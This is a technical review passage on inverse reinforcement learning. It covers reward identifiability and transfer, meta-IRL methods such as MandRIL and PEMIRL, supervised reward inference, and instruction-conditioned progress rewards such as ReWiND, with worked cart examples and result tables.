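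Demonstrations in other contexts help narrow down the weights. If the expert goes to A in the context (0.4, 0.6), then 0.4a must be at least 0.6b, so a/b is at least 1.5. If the expert also goes to B in (0.2, 0.8), a/b is at most 4. The remaining weights all lead to the same choice in every context except those whose first coordinate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The learner's earlier step, to a = 1.2 and b = 0.7, gives a ratio of about 1.7 and fits all four demonstrations. It still sends the agent to B in the context (0.3, 0.7), where the true rewards are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. This mistake loses only 0.2 in reward, because A and B are worth nearly the same close to the point where the expert switches (a first coordinate of 0.25).

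A learner that can choose its source tasks should request a demonstration for the context in the middle of the undecided range, which halves the range each time. Seven such demonstrations narrow it to less than 1% of all contexts, while contexts drawn at random take about 200. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves a similar result for a learner that chooses the transition probabilities instead of the goal. A logarithmic number of experiments then recovers the reward as fully as theory allows. If the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, greedily picking the most informative one is close to optimal.

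A noisy expert would make this much easier. Suppose the odds of choosing one place over the other grow exponentially with the difference in reward. In the context (1, 0) the expert goes to A 95% of the time, and in (0, 1) it goes to B 73% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 3 and 1, which are the true weights, so the two pure tasks are enough to determine the rewards for any mixture. But this works only if the expert's choices are equally sensitive to reward in both tasks. An expert with a = b = 1 whose choices were three times as sensitive in the first task would produce the same percentages.

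### The same goal under new dynamics

Most theorems about reward transfer assume noisy experts of this kind, usually with a known noise level. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, list all the rewards that fit one such expert with policy π:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

λ is the noise level and v can be any function of the state, so shaping leaves one free number per state. That is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

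The difference between the owner's reward and its shaped version can cause failures once the environment changes, even though both explain the original demonstrations perfectly. Suppose someone crosses the workshop cart's motor wires, so that the command "right" now drives it left. Under the owner's reward, which is given for being at the bench, the cart learns to use "left" and gets there. The shaped reward gives 9 for the command "right" at the shelf and subtracts 9 for "left" at the bench, so a cart that keeps choosing "right" stays at the shelf and collects 9 on every step.

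A demonstration from the rewired workshop would rule out the shaped reward. When two experts share a reward but have different dynamics or discount factors, there are two unknowns per state and one equation for every state and action, because the reward there must be the same for both experts. Cao and colleagues use these equations to determine the reward up to an additive constant when the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple test for whether they do. For n states, the matrix of these equations must have rank 2n − 1. The two workshops pass, with a rank of 3 for two states. A grid of 100 cells also passed when the probability of the agent's moves going astray differed between experts.

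Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward fails the test, however many experts there are, whenever the state includes an exogenous variable (one that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather). A reward can still be useful without being identified. In a windy grid with 400 states, a reward recovered from experts under four wind distributions was enough to train an optimal agent for a new distribution, although it was visibly different from the true reward. Knowing the right features helps too. In a model of company investment, also with 400 states, the matrix had a rank of only 552 when the test required 799. But when Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment), two experts determined the weights exactly.

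These results assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues let it depend on the next state as well, which makes transfer much less reliable. Suppose that driving right from the shelf gets the cart to the bench 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping back. A reward of 0 for arriving and 9 for slipping back has the same average of 0.9, so no one can tell the two apart from demonstrations in that workshop. On a wetter floor, where the cart slips 20% of the time, the averages are 0.8 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can have any average in the new one. A designer who wants a reward to transfer should therefore keep the next state out of it, unless the task depends on the next state.

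The rank test also assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how badly this can mislead. The true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect in the first expert's environment and almost none in the second's. The two environments pass the rank test, but the true reward with its sign flipped explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment where actions do matter, an agent trained on the flipped reward steers towards the wrong state.

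Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour address this by measuring how different the two experts' environments are, using the angle θ between their sets of shaping terms. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times ε̂ / sin²(θ/2). For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times larger. They confirmed the trend in a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the environments more different, and the learned reward worked better under a south wind. With a single expert, they can guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics. The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a noise level of 1, one factor alone is e²⁰, or about 500 million.

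Two more recent papers consider what to do without ideal experts. Kim and colleagues ask when adding another imperfect demonstrator helps. The new demonstrator is guaranteed to rule out some rewards if it visits state-action pairs the others did not and is close enough to optimal. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered ten pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, the stated limit on its shortfall from optimal must be below 0.02, on a scale where the rewards of all the pairs sum to 1. They also prove that the right set of rewards can be recovered from demonstrators who are all far from optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's stated limit.

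In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume that the learner will get no more data and must pick one reward from the feasible set. Picking an arbitrary member is too optimistic, and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. They instead average over a bounded part of the set and give a formula for the result. How good the average is depends on its weights. In the example with A and B, weighting all a and b between 0 and 1 equally gives a = b = 0.5, which sends the agent to the wrong place in the context (0.4, 0.6).

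### Which tasks must someone demonstrate?

In all these transfer theorems, the experts share one goal and only the dynamics or the discount factor change. The owner can use the theorems to check whether a reward for taking crates to the workbench will still work after the cart gets new wheels, but they don't cover the reward for taking crates to the loading dock.

Making the context part of the state doesn't solve this problem, even though it combines all the goals into one reward function. The context is then an exogenous variable, since the agent's actions don't change it, and the result of Rolland and colleagues rules out full identification. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because adding a different constant to the reward in each context doesn't change any choice. The more serious problem is that without a formula linking the contexts, a demonstration in one doesn't constrain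 the reward in another. All the generalisation to new goals in contextual IRL comes from assuming a form for the map, such as cᵀWφ(s).

If the linear form is right, the source tasks must at least use every coordinate of the context. The subgradient for row i is multiplied by cᵢ, so if cᵢ is zero in every source task, that row keeps its initial values. The weights on a feature also stay at their initial values if the expert and the learner always collect that feature equally, as with noise when nobody is asleep in any source task.

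The number of tasks needed depends on what each demonstration reveals. If the data from each context determine its reward weights on a scale common to all contexts, then d linearly independent contexts are enough to recover the map by solving linear equations. Determining the weights and their scale from one context usually requires a noisy expert with a known noise level, plus either a short list of features or demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics. Perfect experts reveal only which option is better, so the learner also needs mixed contexts on both sides of each point where the expert's preferred option changes. Pure tasks are the natural ones to demonstrate first, but they are the least useful for locating these points.

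Mixed contexts are also the only way to test whether the linear form is right. Suppose B has an extra reward of 3c₁c₂. This term is zero in both pure tasks, so demonstrations of those tasks reveal nothing about it, even if the expert is noisy, and the learner finds a = 3 and b = 1 as before. In the context (0.4, 0.6), the learner then wrongly chooses A, which is worth 1.2, over B, which is worth 1.32.

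A neural network can represent such a term, but no small set of contexts determines the map it learns. It needs demonstrations near every context in which people will use it. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 different contexts with two coordinates and 8,008 with seven. Demonstrating 8,008 tasks is impractical, even for a grid this coarse, so the demonstrations should cover the mixtures that users are likely to ask for.

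## Building a prior over rewards from other tasks

Contextual IRL needs someone to describe every task as a vector of numbers. Meta-IRL works without such descriptions, but researchers designed it for the few-shot case, where they usually have between one and a few dozen demonstrations of the target task to update the reward prior.

### A starting point for the reward

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward network so that a few small corrections turn it into the reward for a new task. Their method, MandRIL, repeats four steps:

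1. Pick a source task and split its demonstrations into two groups.
2. Start from the shared weights θ and run maximum-entropy IRL on one group for one or a few steps. A single step gives φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations and α is the step size.
3. Check how well the reward with weights φ predicts the other group.
4. Adjust θ so that this prediction improves, by differentiating through step 2.

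Step 2 uses the visits predicted under the current reward, so the learner must know the transition probabilities and solve the task again for every update. On a new task, the learner performs only step 2. Xu and colleagues found that making more updates on the new task than in training, up to 20, helped.

The weights θ act as a prior because a few gradient steps cannot move the reward far from its starting point. If the loss is quadratic, stopping early is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues call this interpretation a coarse approximation for deep networks.

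The first test of MandRIL was a map game. Each task used three of 100 character and building images, one as the goal and two as obstacles, and the learner saw demonstrations in one layout and had to plan in another. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL clearly beat every alternative, and learning from scratch caught up at about 20. Crossing dirt was penalized less than crossing grass in every task, so the network could learn that in advance, but it had to learn which image was the goal from the demonstrations.

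The harder test used the same simulated houses and task split as Fu and colleagues, but without the written commands. The table gives success rates on new tasks.

| Reward | Fetch, familiar houses | Go to, familiar houses | Fetch, new houses | Go to, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL, five demonstrations | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| From scratch, five demonstrations | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
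| Ordinary pretraining, five demonstrations | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL, no demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

Ordinary pretraining, which fits one reward to all the source tasks, did worse than no pretraining. MandRIL helped most with fetching. Its published overall scores are 77.3% in familiar houses and 82.6% in new ones, but the mix of tasks implied by the other rows of the results table would put them nearer 72% and 80%.

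The bottom row directly measures a meta-learned prior with no demonstrations to update it. Overall, it succeeded on 20.7% of tasks in familiar houses and 25.3% in new ones. Success drops steeply from five demonstrations to zero. Even the 20.7% is hard to interpret, because there is no score for an untrained reward to compare it with.

Meta-training also doesn't optimize performance with zero demonstrations. Suppose crates go to the workbench in 60% of source tasks and to the loading dock in 40%. The reward has one weight per place, and the learner takes one step of size 3 on one demonstration. After that step, three starting points do equally well, and no other does better. They initially give the workbench a probability of 95%, 39% and 10%. From any of them, one demonstration raises the probability of the right place to 96% if it is the workbench and 94% if it is the dock, because the update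 is larger when the starting point is more wrong. Without a demonstration, the second and third send the cart to the dock, the less common destination, whereas a learner trained for zero demonstrations would give the workbench a probability of 60%.

### A latent variable for the task

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses one reward network for all tasks and gives it an extra input, m, that identifies the task. The system, PEMIRL, infers m from a demonstration, and the training demonstrations don't need to be grouped by task.

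PEMIRL trains three networks together. An inference network reads a demonstration and outputs m. A policy then acts with that m, and the reward network f(s, a, m) learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's, using the estimate

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s, m) )

where D is the probability that an action came from the expert. The policy in turn learns to earn more of this reward. Nothing so far forces the reward network to use m, so Yu and colleagues add a term that rewards it when m can be recovered from the behaviour it produces. Without that term, the average return in one maze test fell from −14 to −39.

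For a new task, PEMIRL infers m from a single demonstration and holds it fixed. If the environment has changed, it then trains a new policy on the resulting reward. The table rescales the published returns so that random behaviour scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. The right-hand column shows results for the same kind of adversarial IRL without m, trained on demonstrations from all the tasks at once.

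| Task | PEMIRL, one demonstration | No task variable |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point in a maze | 95% | 72% |
| Walk forwards or backwards (simulated ant) | 88% | 18% |
| Sweep an object to a point | 89% | 51% |
| Push a mug to a point | 95% | 66% |

Yu and colleagues say that the system without m learns an "average" reward, which makes it the closest thing in their experiments to having no target demonstration. Its maze scores are misleadingly good. The true reward there depends on the distance to the goal, so an agent that heads for the middle of the possible goals gets most of the return without reaching any of them. There is no useful middle between forwards and backwards, which probably explains the 18%.

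The learned reward also worked when the environment changed. When the barrier in the maze moved to the other side, an agent trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9, close to the expert's −5, while the policies that copied behaviour scored about −29. But the tasks are only mildly new, since the maze, sweeping and pushing tests use new goal positions and the ant has only two tasks in total.

PEMIRL infers its context variable m from a demonstration, so without one it has no m. During training, it infers m from randomly chosen source demonstrations, and doing the same at test time would give the reward of a random source task. Averaging the reward over many such values of m would be better, because an agent that is uncertain about the reward should maximize its mean. Yu and colleagues tested neither approach.

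SMILe, another system from 2019, also conditions on a task variable, which it cannot infer without demonstrations. BASIS, from 2022, learns a set of features by training on source tasks with known rewards, then fits weights on those features to a few demonstrations. Without demonstrations, it cannot fit the weights.

### Few-shot IRL in 2026

Both 2019 methods need to simulate or practise the source tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, drop that requirement, because a robotics lab may have recordings from many kitchens but no way to rebuild them. Their method, MPG, uses demonstrations of the source tasks, a few demonstrations of the target, and practice on the target alone. Its reward is

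R = d(s, a) + λ( p(s) − p(s′) )

The score d comes from a network that takes a target demonstration and predicts whether an action is what an expert at that task would do. The network is trained with pairs from the same source task as matches, and with pairs from different tasks and the agent's own attempts as non-matches. The function p estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest demonstrated state, so the second term rewards the agent for moving back toward the demonstration.

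On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, with between 2 and 25 target demonstrations each, MPG averaged 81.2% success, 24.7 percentage points above the best rival on each task. PEMIRL averaged 11.0% under the same training budget, although it had to spread its practice over all the tasks and, unlike the others, did not start from a cloned policy. Without the source-task demonstrations, MPG lost most of the benefit of d. More target demonstrations usually helped until success levelled off, and on a button-pressing task five were enough for 80% success.

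None of Liu and Zhang's curves includes zero demonstrations, and MPG could not produce a reward without any. The network for d would have no demonstration as input. Training holds p at zero at demonstrated states and pushes it up everywhere else, so with no demonstrated states, p would rise to its maximum everywhere and the second term would vanish. Feeding in a source demonstration instead would make MPG reward the source task.

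| Method | What it learns from the source tasks | Output with no target demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | A starting point for the reward's weights | The starting point, with 20.7% and 25.3% success |
| PEMIRL | A reward that depends on a task variable | The reward of a random source task, or an average |
| BASIS | Features | No reward until something supplies the weights |
| MPG | A test for expert behaviour, given an example | No reward |

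Another limit of MPG is that its reward keeps changing as the agent learns, and Liu and Zhang say that this reward can't train a new policy from scratch. MPG is a good way to learn one task from few demonstrations, but it doesn't produce a reward that can be reused elsewhere.

### Goals and mistakes can look the same

Meta-IRL assumes that the experts in the source tasks were good at them. Suppose a driver always moves the workshop cart to the right, toward the bench and away from the shelf. He may want it at the bench and know how to get it there, he may want it at the shelf and choose the wrong action every time, or he may go right out of habit and not care where the cart ends up. All three explanations predict the same action in every state, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

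Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general, because behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's reward and how they turn rewards into actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it. The ambiguity is worse than in the feasible reward set, which is defined by assuming that the expert is optimal.

One response is to assume a model of how people make mistakes, but Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward. For instance, the usual model of a noisy expert leads to the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Hong and colleagues later found that, in tasks with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

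Adding source tasks doesn't correct for a habit that all the demonstrators share. If every driver stops the cart a metre short of the bench because the brakes are poor, meta-IRL will learn a prior that favours rewards for stopping there, and each new source task will strengthen that prior.

### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the problem with supervised reward inference, which uses source tasks with known rewards. For each source task, the method needs some behaviour, which can be bad, and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One network turns the behaviour into a task code ψ. Another predicts the reward from a state and ψ, and training minimises the squared error of the predictions.

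The squared error matters because the prediction that minimises it is an average. Suppose a hurried worker left the crate at the paint booth in 100 source tasks, and the owner had wanted it at the dock in 70 of them and at the booth in 30. From that behaviour, the network learns to predict a reward of 0.7 for the dock and 0.3 for the booth, whereas ordinary IRL would assign the higher reward to the booth.

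Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of source tasks grows, the predicted reward converges to the average of the possible rewards given the behaviour, and the resulting policies approach the highest expected return achievable from the same behaviour. If the predicted reward is within δ of that average everywhere, the loss in expected return is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.01 therefore reduces the expected return by at most 0.2.

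The theorem has technical conditions, such as bounded returns and continuous rewards. It also makes more demanding assumptions, that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds the global minimum, and that the labelled states cover everywhere the agent might go. Most importantly, the people in the target task must behave like the people in the source tasks. The theorem doesn't require a model of their mistakes, but it doesn't apply if the mistakes in the target task are different.

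The main experiments used Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. A score of 1 means the arm or the object ends at the goal, and 0 means it gets no closer than it started. In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never touched the object. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward and zero or less for standard imitation methods. Demonstrations that consistently headed for the wrong place also worked well, as long as the network could learn to reverse the error. Most failures came from poor coverage, when the policy reached states unlike any labelled ones and the network mistakenly gave them high rewards.

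Most of these experiments use rewards from 1,280 source tasks, and a designer who can write that many can arguably write one more. This objection is fair for Meta-World, where the tasks differ only in where the goal is. The method would be more useful where people can label past outcomes but can't write a formula for them. Schwarzer and colleagues leave rewards estimated from sparse labels or preferences to future work.

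Unlike meta-IRL, this method has a well-defined answer with zero demonstrations. With no behaviour as input, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward over the source tasks. For the crate, that gives the same 40% success rate as before. If each source task came with an instruction instead of behaviour, the same training would give the average reward among tasks with that instruction, which is a zero-shot reward.

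### Is there a neutral prior?

When no source tasks are available, many researchers use a prior meant to be uninformative. The most popular one draws the reward for each state-action pair independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior is biased, because it makes some policies much more likely to be optimal than others.

The bias is large even for the workshop cart. With a discount of 0.9 and the four rewards drawn in this way, "always right" and "always left" are each optimal in 34% of draws. Switching ends on every step is optimal in 29%, and staying at the current end in only 3%, because that requires the two ends to be worth almost the same. So a learner that has only seen an expert keep the cart at the bench will assign 92% probability to the expert also driving there from the shelf.

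Lazzati and Metelli's alternative limits the values and advantages that a reward produces rather than the reward itself. Each of the four policies then gets an equal share, and the learner in the example would be only 50% sure. Under this alternative, the average of the rewards that fit an optimal expert is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for the other actions there. For a maximum-entropy expert, the average is the logarithm of each action's probability.

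The even-handed prior isn't obviously better. People who move carts usually care where the carts end up, so 92% may be closer to the truth than 50%. Without demonstrations to update it, the even-handed prior also gives every action the same average reward, so like the other uninformative priors, it is useless for zero-shot IRL.

A more informative prior can come from people's actual goals. Davidson and colleagues, in *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), asked people to invent games in a simulated room and wrote each game as a short program that scores how someone plays it. They also built a model that generates new programs of the same kind. Such a prior can give a sensible probability to a new goal that combines familiar parts, such as throwing a ball into a bin from an unusual place.

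Recorded behaviour can also inform the prior over rewards. Many zero-shot reinforcement learning agents train on rewards of the form φ(s)·z, with the direction of z chosen uniformly at random. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* shows that this wastes training because most random rewards hardly distinguish good policies from bad ones. Averaged over random directions, the variance in return between policies is the total variance of the behaviours' feature counts divided by the number of features. If behaviour varies in only two of 50 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 2/50, or 0.04. Drawing directions from within those two would raise the average to 1.

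The proposed remedy takes a random stretch of recorded behaviour, adds up its discounted features and uses the direction of the total as z. This improved performance on new rewards by 20% on average. The recorded behaviour need not be optimal for the reward it suggests, but the rewards concern things an agent can do in this environment. However, even reasonable goals become unlikely if nobody pursued them in the recordings. For example, if no cart in the data went near the loading dock, few training rewards will favour going there.

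### How many source tasks, and how varied?

Rare goals set a minimum on the number of source tasks. The scrap skip is the right destination for 10% of crates, so there is a 12% chance that 20 randomly chosen source tasks include no skip task. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 44 tasks, or about 460 for a goal that comes up 1% of the time.

In 2000, Baxter analysed how many tasks and examples are needed to learn a shared representation in ordinary supervised learning. If the representation has W parameters and each task adds k of its own, the number of examples needed from each of N source tasks grows roughly with k + W/N, so adding tasks reduces the number needed from each. For the representation to suit new tasks as well, N must grow roughly in proportion to W. This is a worst-case bound, and neural networks often need far fewer tasks. In 2020, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin added a condition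 on the variety of the source tasks. Their bound depends on the direction in the shared features that the source tasks use least, so a learner trained on a hundred tasks about speed and one about noise learns little about noise.

These results don't cover IRL, where the learner sees actions instead of correct answers. The theorem of Schwarzer and colleagues does cover rewards, and it requires only the number of tasks to grow, not the number of labelled states in each. But it gives no rate. Their experiments are more informative, at least for tasks that differ only in the goal's position. These are the scores for moving an object to a goal, learned from demonstrations in which the arm circled around the wrong place:

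| Source tasks | 100 labelled states each | 1,000 each | 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Spreading the labels over more tasks works better. Training on 320 tasks with 1,000 labels each (320,000 in total) gave a score of 0.77, while 80 tasks with 10,000 labels each (800,000 in total) gave only 0.50. On the easier point-reaching problem, 1,280 tasks with 100 labels each scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for 80 tasks with 10,000 each.

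Liu and Zhang's results are less clear. Success at block stacking rose when they increased the number of source tasks from two to four, then levelled off at up to eight. For pulling a lever, extra tasks made almost no difference. Their source tasks are more varied than Schwarzer and colleagues', since the lever and door-lock tests draw on demonstrations of turning dials, opening taps and closing drawers. But MPG also had demonstrations of the target task in every test, which may have provided the information that extra source tasks would otherwise have added.

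## Training a reward model that reads instructions

A written instruction can supply some of what meta-IRL gets from target demonstrations. Without demonstrations, MandRIL's reward succeeded on 20.7% of new household tasks in familiar houses. In earlier work with the same houses and task split, Fu and colleagues attached a command to each task, and their reward succeeded on 51.9%.

LC-RL is maximum-entropy IRL with one reward network for all the tasks. Each update uses ten demonstrations of one source task and solves that task exactly under the current reward. The network receives the command and four small images, one for each compass direction, in which each pixel is labeled with an object category. It turns the images into one list of numbers and the command into another, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and computes the reward from the products. Solving a task exactly requires a map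 of the house, but the reward depends only on what the agent sees and does, so an agent can use it in an unmapped house.

The table sets LC-RL's success rates on new tasks beside MandRIL's.

| Method | Fetch, familiar houses | Go to, familiar houses | Fetch, new houses | Go to, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL, no demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| LC-RL, command only | 56.7% | 47.8% | 32.1% | 39.4% |
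| MandRIL, five demonstrations | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Cloned policy, command only | 10.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% | 17.2% |

The networks differ, so the comparison is rough. For fetching in familiar houses, a command was about as useful as five demonstrations. It was much less useful for "go to" tasks, perhaps because some houses have two beds and "go to the bed" could mean either. The cloned policy did worst in most columns. It has to work out both a destination and a route from the command, and the route differs in every house.

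These LC-RL figures come from agents that planned with a perfect map. When Fu and colleagues used DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, success on new tasks fell to about 8%, partly because random exploration almost never reaches the goal. Success was only 8% or 9% even with a reward network trained directly on the true rewards. Adding a shaping term computed from the true optimal values, which steers the agent towards the goal, raised success in familiar houses to 59% with that network but only to 14% with LC-RL. Fu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from small spurious bumps in the rewards that IRL produces. These don't affect an exact planner if there is a large reward at the goal, but an agent that hasn't found the goal yet follows them.

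Zhou and Small later used adversarial IRL for the same purpose, with a generator that relabels trajectories and creates additional goals so that training covers a wider range of instructions. But most newer robot systems have dropped IRL's objective and use a reward that rises steadily as the robot approaches the goal.

### Progress as a reward

A progress reward estimates how far a task has advanced, from 0 to 1. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a signal for final success doesn't indicate whether an agent is moving forward, standing still or undoing its own work. A progress reward does, and its training labels take almost no effort to produce, because frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T.

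As in supervised reward inference, a network that minimises the squared error learns an average:

R(video so far, instruction) ≈ E[ t/T | video so far, instruction ]

Suppose two drivers deliver crates with the workshop cart, and each recording has ten frames. One driver spends two frames loading and the other spends four. The moment the crate is on the cart is labeled 0.2 in one recording and 0.4 in the other, so if the network can't tell the recordings apart, it learns the average, 0.3. The reward therefore measures how much of the demonstrators' time has usually passed by that point, which is only loosely related to how much work is left.

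Progress is also harder to judge than success. An image of an open drawer may show the end of one task or the start of another, so its score has to depend on the instruction. The score also has to depend on what happened earlier, since a crate beside the cart may be waiting to be loaded or may have just fallen off.

Learning from t/T requires no planning and no model of how the demonstrator chose actions, so it takes much less computation than LC-RL. However, it lacks the guarantee that ties ordinary IRL to the expert's behaviour. Minimising the squared error does not ensure that the best policy under a progress reward resembles the demonstrations, so the reward has to be tested by training agents on it.

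### How ReWiND builds its reward

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) aims to teach a robot a new task from a sentence. It starts with about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 other tasks, recorded where the robot will work. It adds about 356,000 recordings, with about 59,000 different instructions, from Open X-Embodiment (Open-X), a pooled collection of data from many robots.

In most training examples, the network learns to predict t/T for each frame. In the remaining fifth, it receives a video with the instruction for a different task, and the target is zero for every frame. Without these mismatched pairs, the network could ignore the instruction and still fit the labels.

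All the recordings show successes, but a robot that is learning mostly fails. A network trained only on successes may give high rewards to failures, and collecting real failures takes a lot of work. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore make synthetic ones by playing part of a video backwards. If a robot picks up a cup and the video then reverses, it looks as though the robot dropped the cup.

Take a demonstration with ten frames, cut it at frame 6 and rewind three frames. The last four frames of the original drop out, and the new video looks like this:

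| Position in the new video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Each picture keeps its old label, but rewinding changes the link between the label and the length of the video. The ninth frame has a target of 0.9 in the original recording and 0.3 in the rewound video, so a network that only counts frames gets a large error. ReWiND rewinds 80% of its training videos. In a tenth of those, it rewinds only the last three frames to imitate an attempt that almost succeeds. Some rewound videos are physically impossible, but a robot will never produce those, so mistakes about them shouldn't matter.

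A language model also writes several paraphrases of each instruction for the robot's own tasks. Two frozen pretrained encoders, DINOv2 for images and MiniLM for sentences, turn the inputs into lists of numbers, and training updates only a small four-layer transformer on top of them. With around 100 local demonstrations, retraining the encoders sometimes made generalisation worse.

Transformers usually get a positional embedding for each frame, but the network could then infer progress from the embedding instead of the video. ReWiND adds one only to the first frame, which gives the network enough information about order to distinguish pulling from pushing.

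### From a reward to a working robot

The robot still has to practise the new task, and starting from scratch would take too long. So the trained reward model first labels the source-task demonstrations with rewards. A policy that also takes instructions as input then learns from these recordings through offline reinforcement learning, without moving the robot. The robot then attempts the new task and updates the policy using the rewards for its own rollouts.

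The reward at each step is

r = R(video so far, instruction) + bonus, if the task has just succeeded

In simulation the bonus is 200, which is more than a robot can earn from the steps alone, because an attempt lasts at most 128 steps and each step earns about 1 at most. Success ends the attempt, so without the bonus a robot could earn more by hovering just short of the goal than by finishing. With the bonus, finishing always earns more. The simulator, rather than R, determines when the task has succeeded, and on the real robot a person does this.

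Zhang, Luo and colleagues considered replacing the person with a threshold on R, but rejected the idea because R covers a different range on each new task. The same value of R may indicate a finished task under one instruction and a nearly finished task under another.

### Seventeen new tasks in simulation

The simulated experiments used Meta-World, with 20 source tasks and five demonstrations of each. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested the reward on 17 other tasks, mostly by rank correlation. This statistic compares two orderings of the same items. For n items it is

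ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between an item's places in the two orderings. Suppose five frames of a successful video get rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Their order by time is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their order by reward is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Two frames are out by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal −1, and unrelated orderings about 0. Only the order counts, so a reward that rises by a thousandth per frame can score as well as one that climbs from 0 to 1.

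On successful videos of the 17 new tasks, ReWiND's rewards had an average rank correlation with time of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for the next-best model, a fine-tuned video model called VLC. When people reworded the instructions, such as "shut the door" instead of "close the door", ReWiND averaged 0.74.

A more demanding test used rollouts from agents at various stages of training, grouped for each task into failures, near-successes and successes. The reward had to rank the three groups in the right order. ReWiND scored ρ = 0.82 and the best rival 0.47. With three groups, swapping two adjacent ones lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5, so 17 tasks would average 0.82 if 11 were in perfect order and six had one such swap.

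Zhang, Luo and colleagues then trained robots on eight of the 17 tasks, with three runs for each. After 100,000 steps, the interquartile mean success rate, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, was 79%, about twice VLC's. An agent trained with only the success bonus stayed near zero, so the higher rate depended on the progress reward. They chose the eight tasks because the pretrained policy already behaved sensibly on them, so 79% is a favourable estimate.

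They also chose the 17 tasks to share at least one characteristic with a source task. Judging by the names, 15 of them are closely related to one of the 20 source tasks. For example, the source tasks include opening doors, windows and taps, and the 17 include closing them. Similarly, the robot presses a handle from one side in a source task and from another side in one of the 17. "Soccer" and "sweep into" have no obvious counterpart, but both resemble pushing.

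### An hour on real arms

An hour of practice with ReWiND on a pair of cheap real robot arms raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With VLC's reward, it rose only from 8% to 10%. A person watched the attempts, signalled each success and put the objects back.

Two of the five tasks, separating a blue cup from an orange one and folding a blue towel, were not new. The other three were variations in which the robot had to open a red bin surrounded by clutter, put an orange cup on a red plate that was farther away than in training, and put "the fruit-colored object" in a box.

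It is not entirely clear how new these three instructions were. The list of training tasks in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' appendix includes both opening the red bin and putting the orange cup on the red plate, although elsewhere the appendix mentions only 15 training tasks, which may leave the bin out. The instruction about the fruit-coloured object is the best example of a new one, but the training tasks there included putting a banana and an orange cup in a box.

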